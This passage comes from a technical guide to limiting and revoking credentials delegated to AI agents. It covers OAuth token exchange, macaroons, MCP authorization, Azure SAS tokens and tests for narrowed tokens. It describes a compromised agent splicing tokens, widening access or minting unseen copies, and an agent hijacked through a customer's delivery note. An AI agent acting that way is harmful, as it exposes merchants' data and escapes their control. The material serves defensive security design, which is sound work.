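The agents don't sign their entries either. The authorization server writes the record, and *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a draft extension, says that a service must trust the latest issuer to have preserved it faithfully. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes an attack on this record called chain splicing, which became public on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026. The standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same job. A compromised agent could combine a subject token from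 the weekly summary with an actor token from a tax audit, and the server would sign a record of a delegation that never happened.

The token exchange standard defines nested `act` claims for recording the chain of delegation, and includes an example. Prakash is therefore wrong about the standard when he says, in his paper on the Agent Identity Protocol, that a token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. He is right about impersonation tokens, and about servers that choose to omit `act`. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say more accurately, in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, that the standard permits a record but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating it. For example, it doesn't specify whether a server should list an agent twice when that agent makes two exchanges in a row.

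### Finer limits and protection against theft

The agent's new token still covers every order in every shop. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` for more precise limits. As an example of a permission that scopes can't express well, Lodderstedt and colleagues give a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. For the weekly summary, the software could send:

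`[{"type": "orders", "actions": ["read"], "shop": 17, "from": "2026-11-23", "to": "2026-11-29"}]`

The platform has to define this type of permission, and its orders service has to enforce every field. Sweeney notes that the standard also has no rules for narrowing such permissions when one agent delegates to another, so the server needs its own way to determine that access to shop 17 alone is narrower than access to shops 17 and 18.

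The token also remains a bearer token. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* lets the server tie a token to a key pair. The client signs a short JWT with its private key and sends it with the token request, then signs a new JWT for every call to the service.

In the merchant's case, the software requests the token but the agent uses it. The agent's signing program therefore has to supply the first signed JWT, or the server will tie the token to the software's key.

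Each signed JWT names the method and address of one request but doesn't cover the body. This makes it less useful for GraphQL APIs such as Railway's, which put the operation in the body. A thief who copied the token and a fresh JWT might be able to send a different operation that the token permits.

### The Credential Delegation Protocol

Sweeney's draft, dated 28 July 2026, combines these standards in a broker. It is another individual proposal to the IETF and expires on 29 January 2027. A delegation server keeps the merchant's tokens and API keys in a vault, and the agent uses them like this:

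1. The merchant connects the platform once, and the server stores the credential. The merchant also sets policies, for instance that reporting agents may read orders.
2. The agent generates a key pair, identifies itself by the public key and asks to read shop 17's orders.
3. If the policies cover the request, the server approves it. Otherwise it asks the merchant on their own device, using an OpenID standard called CIBA. The agent doesn't need a browser.
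4. The server issues a delegation token. It names the merchant in `sub`, the agent in `act`, the permissions in `authorization_details` and the agent's key in `cnf`. Sweeney recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and allows an hour at most.
5. The agent sends its call to the delegation server with the token and a DPoP signature. The server checks both, calls the platform with the stored credential and returns only the reply.

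Because every call passes through the server, the server can count them. Sweeney's example has a limit of ten calls, so the merchant could enforce the limit of 20 requests that most tokens can't express. But the draft doesn't specify whether a sub-agent's calls count against its parent's limit, so an orchestrating agent with a limit of 20 calls might be able to give two sub-agents 19 each.

Before the server creates a sub-agent's token, it has to check that the new permissions are a strict subset of the parent's. Read literally, this prevents an orchestrating agent from passing on all its permissions, even if the sub-agent needs them. The server also signs a receipt that names both tokens and both agents, which should prevent chain splicing.

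Token exchange has only a small part in the design so far because Sweeney reserves it for future services that accept delegation tokens directly. Until then, the server works as a proxy. The draft also contradicts itself, since Sweeney promises no new kinds of OAuth grant in the abstract but asks to register one in a later section.

Sweeney argues that a compromised agent would have no credentials to steal, but it could still leak the orders it reads.

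### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, uses a simpler form of OAuth. The 28 July 2026 revision of its *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the specification if they support authorization. Servers that communicate with a local client through standard input and output should instead take credentials from the environment, where an agent that can run commands may be able to read them.

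If the merchant's software calls the platform's MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request. Its reply gives the location of the authorization server and should list the required scopes. The software then opens the merchant's browser to request consent. It must use PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to stop anyone who intercepts the authorization code from redeeming it, and it must name the MCP server that will receive the token. The MCP server must reject any token issued for another service.

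Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from forwarding the client's token to an API behind it, so the server needs a separate token for that API. If an outside company runs the MCP server and holds a token with all four of the platform's scopes, narrowing the agent's token doesn't narrow the company's token. Only the MCP server's own checks would then prevent the agent from issuing a refund.

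The rules for choosing scopes can make tokens broader than a task requires. If the server's refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a developer could easily list every scope the server has.

Scopes also accumulate, because when the agent needs another permission, the software should request it together with all the scopes it requested before. If the agent once needs `orders:write` to correct an order, its later tokens will have it too. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes this as useful for long tasks that need more privileges as they progress. A merchant who wants a narrow token for each task has to obtain each one separately.

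The core rules don't require token exchange, detailed permissions or DPoP, so a client that follows them may receive an ordinary bearer token with plain scopes. Many servers had no authentication at all in 2025. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found none on about 2,000 MCP servers.

### Four ways to narrow a token

Token exchange differs most from the other methods in who does the narrowing:

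| | Local HMAC derivation | Macaroons | Public-key chains | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow | Whoever has the parent key | Any holder | Any holder, unless the token forbids it | The authorization server, on request |
| Network call for each step | None | None | None | One |
| Who can verify | Services with the parent key | Services with the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the server's public key if the tokens are signed JWTs; otherwise services that can query the server |
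| How fine the limits are | Whatever fields the vendor offers | Any condition the vendor can test | Tool arguments or logical rules | Scopes, or detailed permissions if the vendor defines them |
| Resistance to theft | None beyond a short lifetime or network limit | A caveat can require a private key | Niyikiza's tokens require a private key; ordinary Biscuits don't | DPoP can require a private key |
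| Central policy and audit | None when tokens are made | None when holders add caveats | The verifier can see the chain, but no server approves each step | The server can refuse and record every step |
| Vendor support | Algolia, Azure Storage | Fly.io, PyPI | Biscuit libraries; the other formats are drafts or research | OAuth is common, but vendors may not offer token exchange |

### Server calls for 50 sub-agents

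Suppose the merchant has 45 shops and wants a summary for each. The orchestrating agent starts five regional agents, and each of these starts nine more, one per shop. That makes 50 sub-agents at two levels.

Token exchange takes one call to the authorization server for each agent's token, or 1 + 5 + 45 = 51 calls including the one for the orchestrating agent. With macaroons or public-key chains, the agents need no further calls once the merchant's software has its first token. Local HMAC derivation needs none either, but the merchant's software has to make all 51 tokens itself because the agents don't have the parent key.

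The 51 exchanges would barely slow the merchant down. Exchanges at the same level can run in parallel, so each shop's agent waits for three in a row. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, that adds 150 milliseconds to a job that probably takes minutes. The load is a bigger concern for the platform. If 10,000 merchants like this one start their summaries in the same minute on a Monday morning, its server has to handle 510,000 exchanges, or 8,500 a second.

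If each shop's orders take six requests, the 45 agents make 270 requests in total. Getting a separate token for each request would take another 270 calls with token exchange, while a macaroon holder can make a copy that expires after five seconds for each request without contacting anyone. In Sweeney's design, the delegation server handles all 270 requests anyway, because it makes them on the agents' behalf.

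### Central control or offline narrowing

A central server can use information that a token doesn't contain. It can refuse a token to an agent the merchant has suspended, refer an unusual request to the merchant, or detect that an agent has requested a thousand tokens in a minute. With macaroons, a compromised agent could make a thousand narrower copies of its token offline without anyone knowing.

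The consent screen is also valuable when a merchant connects an unfamiliar app from another company, because it shows which scopes the app requests before the app receives any token. A merchant whose own program narrows a macaroon doesn't need such a screen.

OAuth is also easier to adopt. Prakash, who designed a rival system, considers OAuth the better choice when people log in to services within one organisation, because the software is mature and widely available. A service that accepts exchanged tokens needs to check only one token, not compare every pair in a chain. According to Sweeney, the IETF's OAuth group revised its charter in June 2026 to include agents that act for users.

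If the platform's authorization server goes down for ten minutes, running agents can continue until their tokens expire, but no new sub-agent can get one. With a macaroon or a Biscuit, the orchestrating agent can narrow credentials offline, so it can still start sub-agents and limit what they do. Requesting each sub-agent's token from the server also reveals every delegation to it, which Li and colleagues at Huawei wanted to avoid for privacy reasons.

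Offline narrowing also gives a firmer guarantee that an agent can't widen its access. A macaroon's holder can't remove a caveat, whatever the vendor's policy for issuing tokens. With token exchange, one mistake in the server's policy could let every agent on the platform widen its access. This advantage is smaller for Niyikiza's tokens because they depend on each verifier's comparison.

OAuth is difficult to use across companies because each company usually has its own authorization server. An OAuth extension that the IETF approved for publication in 2026 lets a client exchange one company's token for a statement that another company's server accepts. Sweeney points out that this preserves identities across companies but doesn't limit what each step may do. With a public-key chain, the analytics company needs only the platform's public key and an agreement on what the limits mean.

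For the merchant's original task, one agent working for 15 minutes, token exchange is the best choice if the platform offers it with a safe policy. The single extra call adds almost no overhead, and the platform gets a record of which agent acted. Macaroons suit a platform that checks its own tokens and expects many short-lived sub-agents, while public-key chains are better when outside companies must verify the tokens. If the platform supports neither OAuth nor a chain format but lets customers derive keys locally, as Algolia does, the merchant's software can make each agent's token itself.

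A platform can also combine the methods, because the exchange standard allows the server to issue any kind of token. The merchant's software could make one exchange at the start of the job and receive a macaroon that only permits reading orders and expires after 15 minutes. The server would apply its policy and record the job, and the orchestrating agent could then narrow the macaroon for each of the 50 sub-agents without calling the server again.

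## Expiry, revocation and testing

A service that checks tokens offline can't detect that one has been revoked. Suppose the merchant finds out at 12:05 that a customer's delivery note has hijacked the agent. The agent's token still has a valid signature and ten minutes left, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep returning orders to the agent until 12:15. Ory's *Security model* describes this as a drawback of checking tokens without calling a database. Avoiding that call also means the check adds little overhead and still works when the database is down.

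### When the parent loses its authority

Ory Talos and Shopify both mint tokens on a server, but changing the parent has opposite effects. When somebody revokes a Talos parent key, Talos immediately stops deriving new tokens from it. According to Ory, tokens it has already issued stay valid until they expire. Talos's own check still accepts them because it doesn't look up the parent. If the merchant removes `orders:write` from the parent, existing tokens with that scope keep it.

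Ory promises on its product page that invalidating a parent key "immediately neutralizes all child tokens", which contradicts its documentation. The documentation is more likely to be right because it explains the mechanism. A merchant who had read only the product page might revoke the parent key during a break-in and stop watching too soon.

At Shopify, when a merchant re-authorises an app with fewer scopes, every delegate token immediately loses the scopes that the app lost. If an app has given an agent `read_orders` and `write_orders` and then loses `write_orders`, the agent can still read orders but can no longer change them. Shopify's servers must be checking current permissions as well as what the token allowed when the app created it. The merchant can't use this to stop just one agent, though, because the app and all its other agents lose the scope too.

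Refreshing the app's own token doesn't extend its delegate tokens. The app has to create new ones after each refresh, or its agents will lose access when the old ones expire.

### How long unused tokens stay valid

Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, adds up the 13 unused minutes of a 15-minute token for 100 agents that each run 1,000 two-minute tasks a day:

100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 token-hours

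At any moment, about 900 tokens would be valid for work that had already ended. This example assumes that tasks run in parallel, since 1,000 two-minute tasks would take 33 hours if run one after another. An agent that runs one task at a time can finish at most 720 a day, which reduces the total to 15,600 token-hours.

A three-minute token stays valid for only one minute after each task ends. This cuts the total in Artis's example to about 1,667 token-hours a day, or about 69 leftover tokens at any moment. A thief can also use a stolen token while the agent is still working, which adds 3,333 token-hours a day with either token lifetime. The totals don't measure harm, because an hour of access to refunds is worse than an hour of access to one week's orders.

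The shorter lifetime is a problem for long tasks. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 daily tasks take ten minutes. If agents can't renew their tokens, 5,000 tasks a day fail partway through. An agent can restart a failed summary, but one that was changing orders may leave only some of them changed. If the merchant's software renews each token 30 seconds before it expires, a ten-minute task needs three renewals, so the minting server handles 15,000 extra requests a day. Tokens that last 15 minutes would avoid both the failures and the renewals.

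Renewals also make agents more dependent on the minting server. If it goes down for five minutes, every agent with a three-minute token has to stop. But renewals also let the merchant's software cut off an agent by refusing to renew its token. Artis recommends a default lifetime of five minutes, with a log entry for each renewal and a limit on their number. Without that limit, a thief who could renew a stolen token could use it indefinitely.

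Ory suggests token lifetimes of one to five minutes for sensitive operations and five to 15 minutes for calls between services. It also advises against lifetimes longer than the operator normally takes to recover from an incident. A merchant who needs an hour to notice a theft and react gains nothing from revoking a 15-minute token, because it will have expired by then.

### Withdrawing a token before it expires

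A deny list contains the identifiers of withdrawn tokens. Talos doesn't keep one for derived tokens, so Ory suggests that customers run their own at the gateway in front of their services. The list stays short because the gateway can delete an entry once the token has expired. If a platform withdraws 1,000 fifteen-minute tokens an hour, the list needs at most about 250 entries. But every service has to receive the list, so services can no longer check tokens fully offline, and the platform has to choose whether to accept or refuse requests when the list is unavailable. The merchant also has to know a token's identifier to add it to the list, so a deny list can't block tokens that a thief minted unseen.

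Changing the signing key cancels every token that the old key signed, for all customers and agents. The change may not take effect immediately, because services keep copies of Talos's public keys, and Ory recommends refreshing the copies every five to 15 minutes. If a service refreshed its copy at 12:04 and Talos removed the old key at 12:06, the service could still accept the merchant's stolen token until it expired at 12:15. The side effects are worse for Talos's macaroons, because the HMAC secret behind them also protects its ordinary API keys. Removing that secret completely would disable those keys as well.

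Revocation takes effect sooner when the service checks tokens online. In OAuth, a service can ask the authorization server whether a token is still active, which is called introspection. Duende Software (2026), which makes an OAuth server, explains that revoking one of its reference tokens deletes the server's record, so the next introspection request reports the token as inactive. The merchant must also revoke the refresh token, or the software can use it to get a new access token. Each check adds a network call, and the service can't accept anyone if the authorization server is down. Many services save the answers for a few minutes to avoid this, which brings back part of the delay in revocation.

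Revocation also has to reach the tokens that agents have passed on. Sweeney requires the delegation server to cancel a token within one second and all its descendants within five. His server can do this because it issues every token and handles every call, but agents therefore can't narrow tokens offline. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) defines a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens. That would suit a merchant whose whole account was under attack, but if only the summary agent had misbehaved, it would needlessly stop all the merchant's other agents.

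None of these methods undoes what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that a saved result can outlast the permission to read it, and that a queued message may still go out after the user withdraws approval.

### Revoking one delegation among several

An agent may receive authority from more than one source. Suppose the merchant's orchestrating agent and a tax-audit agent both delegate to the same order-reading agent, which delegates to a charting agent at the analytics company. If the merchant cancels the weekly summary, the order-reading agent should keep its access for the audit.

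Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access in such cases. They treat each agent as a node in a graph and each delegation as an edge. If reach(G) is the set of agents that a trusted starting point can reach in graph G, then revoking edge e should cut off

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it uses the cancelled edge. When the merchant cancels the delegation from the orchestrating agent to the order reader, T is empty because the order reader still has a path through the audit agent.

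Simpler methods can revoke too much access or too little. Revoking everything below the cancelled edge would stop the order reader and the charting agent, and therefore the audit. Without the audit, both agents should lose access, but a system that covers only the platform's own agents would not revoke access for the charting agent, which is at the analytics company.

When the merchant cancels both delegations to the order reader at once, the software has to remove both edges from the graph before recalculating which agents still have access. If it checks each cancellation separately against the original graph, it finds a surviving path both times and revokes no agent's access. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations they tried.

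Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then simulated 1,960 cancellations. Revoking everything below the edge gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the company boundary in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but its own rule defines the right answer, and Liu and colleagues designed the workflows. In public LangGraph applications, 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a node with more than one parent, which is a better sign that the problem is real. But these graphs show how programs run, not who granted which permission.

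Each company signs both its delegations and a list of the delegations its agents have accepted. Another company can then check a revocation without contacting a central server, and nobody can hide a surviving delegation path by leaving it out. The check took about 0.46 seconds for 2,000 agents. A service runs it once per revocation, not on every call.

VERA doesn't deliver revocation notices to services. If a service caches permissions for up to TTL seconds and the notice takes another δ seconds to arrive, an agent making v requests a second can still make v(TTL + δ) requests after its access is revoked. At one request a second, with a five-minute cache and a five-second delay, the agent can make 305 more requests, which could return 30,500 orders at 100 orders per request.

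The rule also assumes that any one delegation is enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs approval from two people. It is also the wrong response if an attacker controls the order reader, because the merchant then has to revoke that agent regardless of who delegated to it.

### The Microsoft exposure of 2023

Someone has to know that a token exists before they can revoke it. In June 2023 the security company Wiz found a link in a public GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI researchers shared image-recognition models. The link contained an Azure shared access signature (SAS) token that should have covered only the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token gave access to the entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

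The signature also allowed its holder to change and delete files. The models' file format can run code when a program loads them, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models and infected people who downloaded them from Microsoft's repository.

The researchers first published the link in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after that date, they extended it to October 2051. Wiz doesn't say why, but the downloads may have stopped working. An expiry date offers no protection if extending it by decades is the quickest way to fix the errors it causes.

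Microsoft's administrators had no list of signatures to check. The researchers had used an account SAS, which the user's browser signs with the storage account's key. Azure takes no part in the signing and keeps no record of the result, so the account still looked private. To cancel this one signature, the administrators had to replace the account key, which also disabled every other signature made with it.

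Microsoft (2023) says that scans of its public repositories had detected the link, but that the system had wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft revoked the signature two days after Wiz reported it, and concluded that the leak had exposed no customer data.

### What Azure offers now

Azure customers can now avoid most of these problems, but they have to choose the safer options. With the user delegation SAS, which Microsoft recommends, a customer can revoke the temporary signing key, which cancels every signature made with it without changing the account key. Azure caches these keys, so revocation may not take effect immediately. The user delegation SAS originally covered only blob and data lake storage, but Microsoft has since extended it to tables, queues and file shares.

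A stored access policy lets the customer change or withdraw access after issuing a signature made with the account key. The signature contains only the policy's name, and Azure looks up the policy's permissions and expiry time on every request, as Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* explains. Each container, roughly a top-level folder, can have only five policies, so a merchant with 50 agents couldn't give each agent its own. User delegation signatures can't use these policies.

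Customers can also set a maximum lifetime for signatures. By default, Azure logs requests whose signatures exceed this limit but still accepts them, according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*. Customers have to select "Block" to reject them. A short limit can break other software, such as Azure File Sync, which needs signatures that last at least three days.

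A customer can rule out a repeat of the 2023 mistake by turning off account-key access. Azure then refuses every signature made with an account key, and Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* warns that any application still using such a key fails immediately. Microsoft enables account keys by default, so somebody can still make the same mistake on an account where the customer hasn't turned them off.

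*Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a public preview of signatures that work only for one named user or program, which must also log in. A stranger who found a link signed this way on GitHub couldn't use it.

### Testing a narrowed token

The merchant should run these tests on a trial account with two shops, invented orders and its own master key. An ordinary program should send the requests instead of the agent, because if the agent declines to issue a refund, the test doesn't show whether the token would have blocked it. Zhou and Zhang likewise argue that evaluations should cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as what the agent does.

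Each test starts with a valid request, which must succeed.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Add a scope: request a child token with a scope its parent lacks, then edit that scope into an existing token | The server refuses to mint the first token (Talos returns a 403 error), and the orders service rejects the second | The server doesn't enforce the subset rule, or the service doesn't check signatures |
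| Delete the time limit from a macaroon | The service rejects it | The service reads the caveats without recomputing the signature |
| Omit the scope field when requesting a token | Shopify refuses. Talos grants all the parent's scopes, and the merchant's software discards the token | An agent could receive the master key's full authority |
| Add a caveat that the platform doesn't know, with a correct signature | The service rejects the macaroon | The platform ignores limits it doesn't recognise |
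| Use a token one minute after it expires | The service rejects it | The service doesn't check expiry, has a slow clock or allows too much leeway |
| Copy a token to another machine | An ordinary bearer token works. A token tied to a private key fails without that key | If the tied token works, the service isn't checking for the key, so a copy from a log is enough |
| Search the agent's environment for the parent credential | No match | The agent can bypass every limit on its token |
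| Revoke the parent, then try old and new tokens every five seconds | The vendor's documented behaviour, within the documented delay | The merchant's plan for a leak rests on a false assumption |

The merchant also has to test what each claim in a JWT does. For example, the program should use a token with the claim `"shop": 17` to request an order from shop 18. If the platform returns the order, the claim has no effect.

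The tests should go through the real orders service, not only the server that checks tokens. Talos can return status 200 for an invalid token, with `is_valid: false` in the body, so a service that checked only the status would accept it.

To check for the trial master key, the merchant can copy the sandbox's files, variables, logs and saved memory to another machine and search them there for the key in plain text and base64, because searching inside the sandbox would mean putting the key there. The program should also confirm that the sandbox can't reach the minting service.

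The revocation test should time each credential separately. Revoking a Talos parent key should immediately block requests for new tokens, but a token derived earlier should work until it expires. The parent key should also stop working immediately, unless the operator has turned on caching. Ory's *Key lifecycle* gives a default delay of five minutes with caching on, and a way to bypass the cache for a single check. The merchant should time ordinary requests as well, since an attacker's requests won't bypass the cache. Okta's *Manage API keys* describes a similar delay, typically up to five minutes, as expected behaviour. With Shopify, the program should re-authorise the app with fewer scopes and confirm that the delegate token immediately loses the removed scopes.

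The merchant should repeat the tests after every upgrade, on every server that checks tokens. Ory warns that older Talos servers ignore a service's request to check a token's audience, so one server that missed the upgrade could accept tokens meant for another service.

### What the logs must record

When the merchant's software creates a token, it should log the token's identifier, the parent's identifier, the agent, the task, all the limits and the expiry time. For every request, the platform should log the token's identifier, the operation, the shop, the decision and the reason for any refusal. Neither log should contain the token itself, and the agent shouldn't be able to change either log.

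The log should record the time, the reason and the number of tokens affected for each revocation. Talos records a reason with every revoked key, and Ory advises choosing "key compromise" whenever it might apply, even if the key was already due for replacement. Sweeney's server returns the number of tokens it cancelled. If the merchant's log lists three live tokens derived from the cancelled one, the server should report at least four cancellations, including the original token. If it reports only two, at least two tokens are unaccounted for.

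Comparing the merchant's token log with Azure's storage logs is the best way to find tokens that nobody meant to create. Azure lets the merchant put a random identifier in a user delegation SAS, and the same identifier appears in the storage logs. The merchant has to turn those logs on, and they record a signature only when somebody uses it. If a request arrives with an identifier that the merchant's software never logged, or with no identifier, somebody else has probably minted a token, and the merchant should revoke the key that signed it.
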